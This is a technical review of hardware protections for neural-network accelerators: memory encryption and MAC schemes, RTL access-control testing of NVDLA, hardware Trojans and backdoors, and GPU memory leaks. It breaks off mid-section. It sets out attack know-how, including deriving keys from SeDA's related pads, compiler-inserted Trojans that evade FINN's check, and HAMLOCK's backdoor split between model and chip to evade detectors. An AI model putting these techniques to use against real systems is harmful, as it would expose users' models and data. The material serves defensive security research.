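An 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic, while one for each 512-byte block adds about 1.6%. A layer with 16 MiB of weights needs 2 MiB of MACs in the first case and 256 KiB in the second. But the chip can check a MAC only when it has the whole block, so with the larger blocks it has to fetch 512 bytes even if it needs just 64.

Version numbers take up additional memory. Intel's original SGX used 56 bits for each 64-byte block, or about 11% of the size of the data. The tree that Hua and colleagues simulated needs four levels to cover 128 MB and six to cover 8 GB, and a read may have to fetch a value from each level. An on-chip cache avoids some of these fetches, but a neural network streams through so much data that enlarging the cache soon stops helping. Some commercial processors omit the version numbers and the tree, so the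 same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Encryption also requires extra circuits. An AES engine that produces 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz can process 16 GB/s. Memory that delivers 3.2 TB/s, roughly the speed of an H100's, needs 200 such engines. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* lists an engine of this speed with 78,800 logic gates that uses 165 picojoules per 16 bytes, so 200 of them would have 15.8 million gates and draw 33 watts. A smaller engine has only 9,200 gates but takes 11 cycles per 16 bytes, so matching the memory's speed would take 2,200 of them, with more than 20 million gates in total.

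Encryption adds much less area and power to a chip with slow memory. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) calculated in *GuardNN* that Google's first TPU, with memory of 34 GB/s, would need 344 very small AES engines, which would add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power.

### Taking version numbers from the schedule

A general-purpose processor has to store version numbers because it cannot predict when a program will write to an address. A neural network runs its layers in a known order, so an accelerator can often compute the version number from its place in the schedule instead of storing it.

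*MgX* describes MGX, a design in which the version of the weights is the number of times the chip has loaded a model. The version of a layer's output combines the current input's number with the layer's number. For input 5,000, the output of layer 12 has the version (5000, 12). The next layer can rebuild this version without fetching anything. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the chip can process 2^56 inputs before it has to change its key. If a layer writes partial results several times, each write gets its own number.

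This removes the need for a tree, since an attacker cannot replace a version number that never leaves the chip. Old data fails the MAC check because the chip checks it against a newer version number. MGX also suits networks that skip some calculations depending on the input, because skipping a version number is harmless as long as the chip never reuses one.

Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on an open-source Xilinx accelerator running four image-recognition networks. Conventional protection, with a tree and one MAC per 64 bytes, increased running time by 15%. MGX, with one MAC per kilobyte, increased it by less than 1%. For training, the increases were 24% and less than 1%, but these figures are rougher because the accelerator could not train a network and they approximated the backward pass by running inference.

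GuardNN, from the same group, applies the idea to a machine whose host processor is hostile. The host decides which operations to run, but no instruction lets it obtain secret data unencrypted. It also gives the accelerator the version number for reading a layer's output. A false number produces garbage but leaks nothing, because the chip uses the host's number only for decryption. A false number can still make the answer wrong, so a user who needs integrity can have the accelerator hash every instruction and sign the result.

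According to *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), TNPU keeps its version numbers in a table in the host processor's secure memory. A tree protects only this table, which is far smaller than a list of versions for every block. TNPU still stores a MAC for each 64-byte block and caches recent MACs on the chip. In *Seculator*'s simulation, the MAC needed was missing from this cache about 35% of the time.

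The same simulation found GuardNN 44% slower than an unprotected accelerator, whereas GuardNN's designers had reported a slowdown of 5% on VGG, an image-recognition network. Much of the gap probably comes from how each group set up its simulator. GuardNN's designers modelled a chip with 24 MB of on-chip memory and matched the amount of data each MAC covers to the chip's large data transfers, which are 512 bytes on their prototype. Shrivastava and Sarangi modelled a chip with a 240 KB buffer and used 64-byte blocks, arguing that 512-byte blocks are impractical because each layer reads its data in a different order. The overhead measured in a rival group's simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a design would perform as originally proposed.

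### One MAC for a whole layer

Shrivastava and Sarangi's own design, later renamed Securator, generates version numbers from a formula. Suppose a layer combines two input channels into three output tiles (rectangular pieces of its output), but the chip has room for only one output tile at a time. The chip processes the first channel and writes three partial results at version 1. It then reads each one back, adds the second channel and writes the result at version 2, so the sequence of version numbers is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2.

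The general pattern is (1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ, where η is the number of tiles written at each version, κ is the last version, and ρ is how many times the sequence repeats for other parts of the image. In the example, η = 3, κ = 2 and ρ = 1. The host processor sends these three numbers, and a small circuit generates the versions from them. Since the sequence restarts at 1 in every layer, the input to AES also includes the layer number, and the key changes with every run.

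Securator keeps no MACs in DRAM. It computes a MAC for each block it writes and XORs it into a single on-chip register, *W*. When a layer reads back its partial results, Securator computes their MACs and XORs them into a register *R*. When the next layer reads data for the first time, their MACs go into a register *F* in the same way. Each version written to memory is counted exactly once in either *R* or *F*, so *W* = *R* XOR *F* if nobody has tampered with the memory. If an attacker returns an old tile, its MACs do not match those XORed into *W*, and the equation fails.

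The check requires the next layer to read all the output at least once. The chip has already computed with the data by the time the check finds an error, and Securator responds by restarting the system.

In simulations of five image-recognition networks, Securator was 16% faster than TNPU. Shrivastava and Sarangi also wrote the new circuits in a hardware description language and estimated their area. The version generator takes up about 1% as much area as the AES circuit, so replacing the table with a formula adds very little hardware.

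### Searching for cheap schedules

Besides using layer-wide MACs, designers can reduce traffic by keeping ordinary block MACs and choosing a schedule and block size that need fewer of them. SecureLoop searches for the best block size alongside the order in which the accelerator loads its tiles. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe SecureLoop's search as more exhaustive than the one in *Obsidian*, but note that it does not cover other security circuits.

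Obsidian covers a traffic shaper, which sends memory requests at a constant rate and adds fake ones when the chip is idle, so that someone watching the bus cannot infer the model's structure. It also covers a circuit that erases leftover plaintext from the scratchpad when the accelerator switches between customers. Both defences affect which schedule is fastest.

The number of possible schedules is enormous. Ten candidates for each of 50 layers would give 10^50 combinations. Obsidian narrows them down as follows:

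1. A fast mathematical model finds between 2 and 16 good schedules for each layer.
2. For each one, Obsidian tries block sizes from 64 bytes to 4 KB. It counts the useful data, the MACs and any data that the chip fetches only to check a MAC, then picks the size with the least traffic.
3. A randomised search combines the layers into 40 promising schedules for the whole model.
4. A slower, cycle-accurate simulator runs these 40. Here Obsidian replaces some of the fake requests with early loads of data for later layers.

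The fast model cut running time by 20.5% on a simulated cloud chip and 8.4% on an edge chip. The slower stage gave further cuts of 9.1% and 12.2%. The starting point was a schedule from a single round of search, with 64-byte blocks, so some of the gain comes from ordinary scheduling that would also speed up an unprotected accelerator.

### SeDA: fitting blocks to tiles

*SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, combines large-scale MACs with a lower-overhead encryption method. A longer paper from February 2026, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, develops the design further.

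One problem they address is overlapping tiles. A filter that covers neighbouring pixels needs some of the same pixels for two adjacent tiles, so the chip reads them twice. This interferes with a layer-wide MAC because a value XORed twice cancels out. The next layer may also use tiles of a different size, which cut across the blocks that the previous layer authenticated.

SeDA used SecureLoop's search to choose its blocks, but its successor calculates them. In each dimension, it sets the block length to the greatest common divisor of *l1* − *o*, *l2* − *o* and *o*, where *l1* and *l2* are the tile lengths and *o* is their overlap. Every tile and every overlap then consists of whole blocks. For example, if tiles of 12 and 8 values overlap by 4, the block length is gcd(8, 4, 4) = 4.

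The calculation is much simpler than a search, but the block can never be longer than the overlap. A common 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time creates an overlap of two, so blocks would be at most two values long in that direction, and the chip would have to compute a very large number of MACs. The published area and power comparison covers only the AES engines, not this hashing.

The successor can store or combine its MACs at several levels:

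| MAC covers | Where the chip keeps it | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| One block | DRAM | Can check any block separately, but adds the most traffic |
| One tile | DRAM or on-chip memory | Fewer MACs, with less choice about what to check |
| One layer | DRAM or on-chip memory | Almost no traffic, but the result comes after the layer |
| All the model's weights | On-chip memory | A single MAC, but the result comes after the whole run |

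With the last option, the accelerator should hold back its answer until the check is complete, because a user might otherwise act on the output of an altered model.

XOR gives the same result in any order, so a poorly designed layer MAC would not detect that an attacker had swapped two blocks. SeDA prevents this by including the address, version, layer number and block position in each block's MAC. This is necessary but not new, because Securator's MACs already include the layer and the position.

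### One AES engine stretched to several pads

The other problem is the number of AES engines. Securator uses four to encrypt a 64-byte block, and SeDA aims to use one. Xuan and colleagues show why reducing the number by applying a single pad to all four 16-byte pieces is unsafe. Neural-network data contains many zeros, and an all-zero piece encrypts to the pad itself. The most common ciphertext in a block is therefore probably the pad, which an attacker could use to decrypt the rest of the block.

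SeDA tries to derive several different pads from one. AES-128 expands its key into a series of "round keys", one for each stage of the cipher. SeDA runs AES once per block to produce a shared pad *S*, then XORs *S* with a different round key for each 16-byte piece. The successor can also XOR several round keys together. Ten round keys give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and the chip uses as many as it needs.

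These extra pads require only a few XOR gates. The successor's estimates for a 28 nm process show area and power staying almost constant as required bandwidth rises to several times that of one engine, whereas adding engines increases both in proportion. This saving matters little for the simulated chips, though. The edge chip has 10 GB/s of memory bandwidth and runs at 2.75 GHz, at which a single engine producing 16 bytes per cycle would supply 44 GB/s. The saving would be much more useful with 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

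The pads are different, but they are not independent. Let *m_i* be the round key, or combination of round keys, for piece *i*. Its pad is *S* XOR *m_i*. For two pieces of the same block, *S* cancels out:

*C_i* XOR *C_j* = *P_i* XOR *P_j* XOR (*m_i* XOR *m_j*)

The address and version affect only *S*. The term in brackets depends only on the AES key and on which round keys the chip chose. If those choices stay the same, an attacker who knows two pieces of one block can calculate this term and use it on every other block encrypted under that key. They then learn how the two corresponding pieces differ in each block, so if they know one piece, they can calculate the other. A block with two pieces of zeros is enough, and the attack that SeDA is meant to stop already relies on zeros being common.

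The original SeDA has a more serious weakness because it uses the round keys in order. In AES-128, the XOR of two consecutive round keys contains three of the later key's four words, and the fourth is easy to calculate. Anyone with a full round key can work back to the original key, so two adjacent pieces of known data could reveal the key to the entire memory.

Xuan and colleagues suggest another method for when the round keys run out: XORing the address and version into the key before expanding it, so that the round keys change from block to block. However, the same calculation would recover the modified key for one block. The address is visible on the bus and the version is often predictable, so the attacker could XOR them out again to obtain the original key.

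The successor picks its combinations at random, which makes recovering the AES key less direct, but it does not explain how the chip would know which combinations to use when it decrypts. If the choice were fixed, the differences between pads would be fixed too. Even if the choice changed with every block, the XOR of any two combinations would be one of the same 1,024 combinations, so an attacker would have at most 1,024 possibilities to consider, compared with 2^128 for independent pads.

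The successor's security analysis argues that XORing a random-looking value with a fixed unknown value gives another random-looking value. This holds for each pad alone, but an attacker sees several pads from the same block. Standard counter mode avoids the problem by giving every 16-byte piece its own input to AES, which requires the engines that SeDA leaves out. The reduction in circuit area therefore comes with weaker security. The flaw does not affect the traffic results, which do not depend on the pads.

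### The 12.3% and 87.6% figures

Both papers simulated a server chip modelled on Google's first TPU and an edge chip modelled on the Samsung Exynos 990. The server chip has a 256-by-256 matrix unit, 24 MB of on-chip memory and 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The edge chip has a 32-by-32 matrix unit and 480 KB of on-chip memory. The researchers used the SCALE-Sim simulator to record each network's memory accesses, then added the accesses that each defence would need. They used Ramulator to estimate how long the memory would take to handle them all. The successor also used DRAMsim3 to estimate the energy these accesses would use.

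The 13 workloads include image recognition, speech recognition, recommendation, a small transformer and the game-playing network AlphaGo Zero. The researchers compared their design with SGX-style protection, which uses a tree, and with MGX, each with MACs for 64-byte and 512-byte blocks. The results below are averages relative to an unprotected chip.

| Protection | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, edge | Extra memory energy, server | Extra memory energy, edge |
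|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA's successor | Almost none | Almost none | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

SeDA increased memory traffic by only 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the edge chip, even though the researchers kept its layer MACs in DRAM for a fair comparison.

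The successor's headline results are a 12.3% speedup and an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency over earlier methods. Both figures match the new design's advantage over MGX with 64-byte blocks on the edge chip. But the MGX proposal uses large blocks to avoid the overhead of small ones. Against MGX with 512-byte blocks, the speedup is about 4.5% on the server chip and 3% on the edge chip.

The energy figure refers to the fall in *extra* memory energy from 12.9% to 1.6%. Total memory energy falls by about 10%, and the accelerator as a whole would save a smaller share because it also uses energy for computing.

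Choosing blocks to fit the tiles still seems worthwhile. With 512-byte blocks, the MACs add only 1.6% to the traffic, yet MGX used 9–10% more memory energy. Much of the difference probably comes from fetching unneeded data in blocks that do not line up with the tiles.

### Errors that do not change the traffic

A cycle-accurate simulator tracks a design's timing clock cycle by clock cycle. It is good for counting memory accesses and comparing how much they delay different designs. The delay depends heavily on the memory the researchers choose. In the MGX study, an unprotected accelerator took 33.7 milliseconds to run AlexNet with one memory channel, 16.5 with two and 14.2 with four. Conventional protection slowed the accelerator much more with one channel, because the chip was already waiting for memory. Results for a chip with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth may therefore not hold for one with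 3.2 TB/s.

These simulations also lack the conditions in which many security faults occur. SCALE-Sim's record contains only addresses and times, so SeDA's results would be the same if every pad were all zeros. A real chip might reset its version counter after a power cut without changing its key, and then reuse old pads. Its AES engine might leak the key through its power draw. The new circuits might also force the whole chip to run at a lower clock speed, but a simulator normally takes the clock speed as given.

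None of these studies simulated a large language model serving many users at once, where memory is constantly reassigned as requests arrive. In that setting, any scheme that derives versions from a fixed schedule would have to ensure that a reused address always gets a new version.

Hua and colleagues took GuardNN further than the other designs by building its encryption into an accelerator on an FPGA, on which they ran four image-recognition networks. Encryption slowed the networks by at most 3.1%, mainly because the three AES engines could not quite keep up. The team calculated that a fourth engine would reduce this to 1.9%. They implemented the integrity checks only in simulation.

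A prototype like this handles real ciphertext, so it can expose mistakes that make decryption fail. It would not expose SeDA's related pads, because the chip would remove exactly the pad it had added and every network would still give the right answer. Finding that kind of flaw requires analysing the cryptography.

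## Checking design code before manufacture: access control and hardware Trojans

Unlike a performance simulator, RTL code contains the security logic itself, so engineers can check whether a defence satisfies its security rules while mistakes can still be fixed just by editing the code. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues note in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that such checks scale poorly to large designs and generally cannot cover combined attacks.

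### Assets, properties and ways to test them

The work starts with a list of assets, meaning whatever an attacker would want to read, change or block. In an accelerator these include the weights and the registers that tell the DMA unit which memory to use. Engineers then decide who should not be able to reach each asset and turn that decision into a property, a rule that the circuit must never break. One access-control property is "a request from an unprivileged program never reaches the configuration registers". In SystemVerilog, a language for designing and testing chips, a simple version is:

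```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (request_valid && !request_privileged) |-> !forward_valid);
```

The assertion requires the module to forward nothing in any clock cycle when a request is present and its sender has no privilege. A real module may take several cycles to forward a request, in which case the assertion would have to allow for the delay.

Simulation is the most direct way to look for a violation. A testbench, code that stands in for the rest of the chip, sends requests to the module and records what comes out. Simulation can run long sequences, but it tests only the requests someone chose to send. A 50-bit request has about 10^15 possible values, and trying each once at a million per second would take 36 years.

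Formal verification covers every possible input value at once. A tool treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for any combination that breaks a specified property, ending with either a proof or a counterexample. Proofs get harder as the design grows, so researchers look for small sets of properties that still cover a whole class of attacks. *VeriCHERI* (2024) presents a method that checks memory isolation in a processor's RTL with only four assertions. Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues found that formal checks of on-chip access control are practical for designs of realistic size (*Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees*, 2023). A proof covers only the properties the engineers wrote, under the assumptions they made about the rest of the chip.

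Information-flow tracking suits secrets that could leak by many routes. Its formal basis is a condition known as non-interference. If *f* gives the output an attacker can see, *P* is the public input and *S* is the secret, then for every *P*, *S* and *S′*:

*f*(*P*, *S*) = *f*(*P*, *S′*)

Changing the secret must never change what the attacker sees. Checking this directly requires two copies of the design. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only one. This method adds a "taint" bit to each signal, sets the bit for secrets, and adds logic that passes the taint along as the secret spreads. If taint reaches an output the attacker can see, the tool reports a possible leak.

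Some of these reports are false alarms. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if a public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is. A crude rule would taint the output anyway. A precise rule also takes the values into account, but it needs more logic. On the largest processor core that Fan and colleagues tested, precise tracking made simulation 144 times slower, so a one-hour simulation would take six days. Their method starts with crude rules and adds precision only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Across six cores, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times.

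They did not test accelerators, which would need a different list of forbidden flows. An accelerator's weights are secret but are supposed to affect its answer, so every correct design would violate a rule that no secret may influence any output. Engineers would have to exempt the answer and check other outputs, such as registers or delays that another tenant can observe.

### NVDLA's configuration bus

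Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used simulation to test access control in the "CSB master" of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. Configuration requests enter through this module, which uses the address in each request to forward it to one of the accelerator's sub-units. Several of these sub-units control DMA and therefore access to the model weights in memory.

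A request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data, one to choose between reading and writing, and one to indicate whether a write needs a reply. None of them identifies the sender or its privilege, so an engineer could not write the assertion above for this module, which has no signal to use as `request_privileged`. The module also cannot refuse a request, because its "ready" signal is fixed at 1.

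The testbench sent 31 requests:

| Test | Requests | Requests that reached a monitored sub-unit |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a memory-interface unit | 1 | 1 |
| Writes to three other DMA-related units | 3 | 3 |
| Read from the memory-interface unit | 1 | 1 |
| Scan of 17 assigned addresses and one unassigned address | 18 | 17 |
| Rapid writes to the memory-interface unit | 8 | 8 |

The testbench flagged all 30 forwarded requests as security violations. The module also accepted the remaining request, the write to the unassigned address, rather than blocking it, but sent it to an internal dummy target that the testbench did not monitor.

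The simulation confirms that the module forwards whatever it receives, which an engineer could also have worked out from the request format and the fixed "ready" signal. The 30 violations do not measure how often an attack would succeed, because the testbench would also have flagged a legitimate driver's write. That write would have contained the same 50 bits, and only a text label in the published test code marks a request as unprivileged.

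Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, because a chip containing NVDLA may not be exploitable if its designer placed a check upstream or if untrusted programs have no route to the bus. On many processors, only the operating system's driver can reach such registers, so a malicious tenant's request would never arrive at the module. A hostile operating system could still send requests, and a simple privilege bit would not stop it, because the operating system is privileged. To stop it, the hardware would have to distinguish the operating system from software inside a TEE.

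### Three fixes and the missing retest

Hasan and colleagues recommend three possible changes:

1. Enforce access control in the interconnect, the on-chip network that carries requests, before they reach the module.
2. Add the sender's identity or privilege to each request, so that the module can check it.
3. Raise the "ready" signal only for authorised requests.

They do not report implementing or retesting any of them. The third change depends on the second, or on some other source of information about the sender. It might also cause a rejected request to wait at the entrance indefinitely and block valid ones behind it. Accepting the request, discarding it and returning an error would avoid this.

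Work on other chips suggests that a check in the interconnect could be small. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes a "bus guard" for a different circuit's configuration registers. After a reset, the guard rejects every access to them until a trusted component claims ownership. It then admits only that component, identified by an ID number, unless the owner hands control to another. The guard takes up the area of about 261 basic logic gates. NVDLA's requests carry no ID, so a similar guard would have to sit at a point where their sender can still be identified.

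Another option is to limit what a badly configured accelerator can do. *AKER* (2021) provides an open-source wrapper that monitors a component's memory requests and enforces an access policy, along with security properties and testbenches for checking the wrapper. Such a wrapper around NVDLA's memory connection might stop DMA from reaching forbidden addresses even if an attacker had written to the registers.

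In *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023) found and fixed a timing leak in Pulpissimo, an open microcontroller design, then proved that the new design was free of this class of leak. They compared two copies of the original design that differed only in a victim program's protected memory accesses. A formal tool searched for any difference that could reach a part of the chip the attacker could later read. Because the search allowed any starting state, properties covering two clock cycles were enough to rule out attacks lasting thousands. The tool found that an attacker could use an on-chip accelerator to record when the victim accessed memory.

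A comparable demonstration for NVDLA would need the following steps:

1. Build a chip design with a trusted and an untrusted requester, and show that the untrusted one can use NVDLA to read or change memory it cannot reach directly.
2. Add the fix and repeat the same attack. Requests from the untrusted requester should fail, while identical ones from the trusted requester should succeed.
3. Run whole neural networks to confirm that the answers have not changed, and measure the extra area and delay.
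4. Attack the fix itself, for example with false sender IDs, requests during a reset or a flood of requests that it should reject.
5. Prove the access-control property for every possible request.

The whole-chip test matters most if the fix is in the interconnect, because NVDLA's own code would then be unchanged and the original module test would still report 30 violations.

### Trojans between the model and the circuit

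Checking a design against security properties finds only the failures that engineers thought to forbid. A hardware Trojan can cause a failure that no property covers, and only after a trigger that engineers did not test. Software generates some accelerator circuits from a trained model, and a Trojan in such a circuit can go undetected because many security checks examine only the model.

FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) showed that someone who controls the compiler could add a Trojan to the circuit without changing the model or its weights. FINN's built-in check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so it misses a Trojan that stays dormant until the circuit has processed several inputs.

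Ahmed and colleagues ran six versions on an FPGA. The most damaging reduced accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs. Both results are about as good as guessing among ten classes. The mildest reduced accuracy by 0.90 percentage points. Speed stayed close to normal, and the Trojans increased the use of each type of FPGA resource by at most 7.5%.

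Running a labelled test set through the finished accelerator would expose the severe versions, since Ahmed and colleagues measured the damage this way. But a tester might accept a loss of 0.90 points as a normal effect of compilation, and a Trojan that stayed dormant throughout the test would not affect the score. Ahmed and colleagues leave evaluating defences to future work.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. A backdoor makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern. The slightly altered model still classifies such inputs correctly by itself, but a hidden circuit in the chip then changes the answer. The simplest version of the attack worked on every input that contained the pattern.

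Two tools that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the altered models. They also missed a conventional backdoor used for comparison, so this result alone does not show that splitting the attack made it harder to find. Tests of tools that look for suspicious inputs are more informative, because two of these tools caught between 81% and 100% of inputs that used the conventional backdoor but were no better than chance at recognising inputs that used HAMLOCK's.

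Amgain and colleagues call the hardware part undetectable, but they ran no hardware Trojan tests. They estimated that the circuit would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power, and argued that ordinary manufacturing variation would hide it. Their argument is plausible for someone measuring a finished chip, but it does not apply to someone with the design files, where even a tiny circuit appears as extra gates. A check of those files would still miss a Trojan that the factory added later.

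### Comparing the circuit with the model

An equivalence checker uses a solver to determine whether two descriptions of a design can ever produce different outputs from the same inputs. If the solver proves that they cannot, no input within the scope of the proof can trigger a Trojan. The method needs a trustworthy description to compare against, and a trained model could serve as one.

*EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can compare a model written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, with a netlist, the list of gates and wires that software produces from RTL. The tool was demonstrated on the dot product of two vectors with two elements each. It proved that the versions matched with 8-bit outputs but found an arithmetic discrepancy with 32-bit outputs. The demonstration is far smaller than a complete accelerator, since a single full layer with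 4,096 inputs and outputs needs 4,096 dot products of 4,096 elements each.

EquivFusion examines circuits with memory over a fixed number of clock cycles, so it could miss a Trojan that activates later. Zhu and colleagues also exclude logic that is mostly control rather than arithmetic, which would leave out much of what a configuration bus does.

Larger proofs are possible with more human effort. In *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) checked whether the commands a compiler sends to an accelerator produce the intended calculation. They verified six operations on two open accelerators, four at the size of the real hardware and two only at reduced sizes. Verifying a full-size fully connected layer exceeded their six-hour limit, and even the smaller version required 25 hand-written conditions to guide the solver.

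Their proofs compare the program with a formal model of the accelerator rather than with its RTL. They can expose a compiler that configures the accelerator wrongly, but they would miss a Trojan in the RTL because the formal model would not contain it. Neither group tested its tool on Trojans, so neither tool has a measured detection rate.

### Recognising Trojans by their structure

Structural detection looks for suspicious arrangements of gates and does not need a trusted copy of the design. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) tested a program named LoRD on netlists from a 2025 contest organised by Cadence, a chip-design software company. LoRD has nine hand-written rules for the contest's ten types of Trojan, because two similar types share a rule.

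| Method | Average F1 score on 40 designs with Trojans | Clean designs correctly cleared, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 0.957 | 95% |
| Top five contest teams | 0.886 | 70% |
| Language model trained on the contest's examples | 0.254 | Not tested |

LoRD identified all 40 infected designs. The F1 score measures how well LoRD located the Trojan. It combines the share of flagged gates that belonged to the Trojan with the share of the Trojan's gates that LoRD flagged, and a perfect score is 1. LoRD wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean designs, as did every contest team. With so few clean designs, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 25%.

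These results are strong for known Trojans, but LoRD has no rule for an unfamiliar type. Nader Tehrani and colleagues developed the rules from the contest's published Trojan code and chose the thresholds using its public netlists, so the hidden designs contained variations on Trojans they had already seen. Several rules also assume that related wires still share a name, which may not be true of netlists from other sources.

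Machine learning could in principle recognise a wider range of Trojans. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *TROJAN-GUARD*, trained neural networks on graphs of RTL designs and reported 98.66% precision and 92.30% recall, which means missing about one positive example in 13. They used their own dataset, so their figures are not directly comparable with LoRD's. Neither team tested its detector on FINN-Tro or HAMLOCK.

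### Monitoring the finished chip

Run-time checks can cover Trojans that the factory adds after the design checks are finished. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia recommended inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. He said such monitoring "can be very effective", but the article gives no detection rate.

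Existing measurements are discouraging. Amgain and colleagues tested two detectors that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and both performed close to chance while the malicious circuit was active. A monitor with access to internal values might do better, but it would need a baseline of normal values for each model, and somebody would have to measure its false alarm rate.

An operator could also recompute a sample of the answers on separate hardware. This would quickly expose a Trojan that corrupts every answer, but not one that acts rarely. If a Trojan changed one answer in a million and the operator rechecked 1% of answers at random, the accelerator would produce an average of 100 million answers before the operator caught a wrong one. The separate hardware would also have to be free of the same Trojan.

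### Tests written by language models

Writing properties and testbenches takes a lot of expert time, and engineers increasingly use language models for it. In the NVDLA study, AI agents produced the asset list, threat model, test plan and test code. Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical uses of these models, because an engineer can review a structured plan against the threat model.

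A language model can also introduce a mistake into the reference that the design is checked against. Verification tools often keep a software copy of the chip's registers, with their addresses, starting values and access rules, and compare the RTL's behaviour with it. *AgentDV* (2026) warns that register details invented by a language model can corrupt this comparison. If the copy wrongly lists a protected register as writable by anyone, an illegal write will pass the test. *AgentDV* therefore derives the copy directly from the chip's specification.

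*MARVEL* (2025) uses a language-model agent to write assertions about the RTL and a conventional tool to check whether the design violates them. The agent has to treat a possible flaw as unverified unless an assertion fails, which filters out many imagined flaws. An engineer still has to examine each failure, because an assertion that forbids legitimate behaviour will fail on a correct design.

A test can also pass when the design is flawed. The access-control assertion for an unprivileged request would pass if the testbench never sent one, or if someone had connected `request_privileged` permanently to 1. Engineers can check for this by confirming that the situation the assertion covers occurs during the test. They can also insert a known flaw and check that the test fails, as Zhu and colleagues did when they reversed the order of a sorting program and their equivalence checker reported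 the mismatch.

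## FPGA prototypes of a modified accelerator: isolating tasks that share a chip

One task may be able to read data that another has left unencrypted in the accelerator's scratchpad, even if DRAM is encrypted and the configuration bus is guarded. Designs that protect only off-chip memory do not address this risk. In *TT-SEAL*, for example, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used an FPGA to test a scheme for encrypting weights in DRAM, and assumed that attackers would find it hard to reach anything inside the chip.

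Closing the gap in hardware requires adding new circuits to the accelerator itself. Researchers test these circuits by modifying an open accelerator design and running it on an FPGA.

### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed such a leak in commercial GPUs. Programs on these GPUs use a fast on-chip memory, called local memory, much like a scratchpad. The affected models didn't clear this memory between programs, so one program could read values left by another user's program. The attacker only needed to be able to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine.

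On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the victim used the GPU. A language model with 7 billion parameters used it about 33 times per query, once for each layer, so each query leaked about 181 MB. This is a small part of the model, but it included the whole input to the last layer, about 4 KB. Since the model was public, the researchers could work out its answers with high accuracy. They had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a version they considered more typical, so the demonstration does not show that the original software leaked as much.

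Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and a test of Intel hardware found no leak. By January 2024, Apple had fixed some of its chips, Qualcomm and Imagination had issued patches, and AMD was still considering what to do. The researchers believed that machine-learning systems in data centres might also be affected, according to a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

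Programs can protect their data by overwriting local memory before they finish. But every GPU program would have to do this, and a compiler may remove the overwrite because the program never uses the result. Hardware that blocks the attacker's read would not depend on programs overwriting their memory.

### One permission check per transfer

*sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a hardware design of this kind for phones and similar devices, where the NPU shares a chip and memory with the processor. The design divides the system into a "secure world" and a "normal world", as Arm's TrustZone does. The secure world has its own memory and trusted software. The normal world contains the main operating system, the NPU's driver and the machine-learning software, all of which may be hostile. sNPU does not address side channels or physical attacks.

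Its first component, the Guarder, controls which memory the NPU can reach. Many chips do this with an IOMMU, a unit that translates the addresses a device requests and checks whether the device may access them. The IOMMU works with small pages of memory and stores only a few recent translations. When it needs another, it has to search tables in memory while the NPU waits.

This system is designed for more complex memory use than a neural network needs. At any moment the NPU needs only a few large blocks of memory, such as a tile of input, a tile of weights and space for the output. The Guarder therefore holds one address translation for each tile in a register. Other registers record which regions of memory the NPU may read or write, and only trusted software can set these permissions.

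The Guarder also makes fewer checks than an IOMMU. An NPU might request 4 KB in a single DMA transfer, which the DMA engine splits into 64 packets of 64 bytes. An IOMMU checks every packet, while the Guarder checks the request once, before the split. Across the networks that Feng and colleagues ran, the Guarder needed about 5% as many translations as an IOMMU, which suggests that a typical request contained about 20 packets.

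### A label on each scratchpad line

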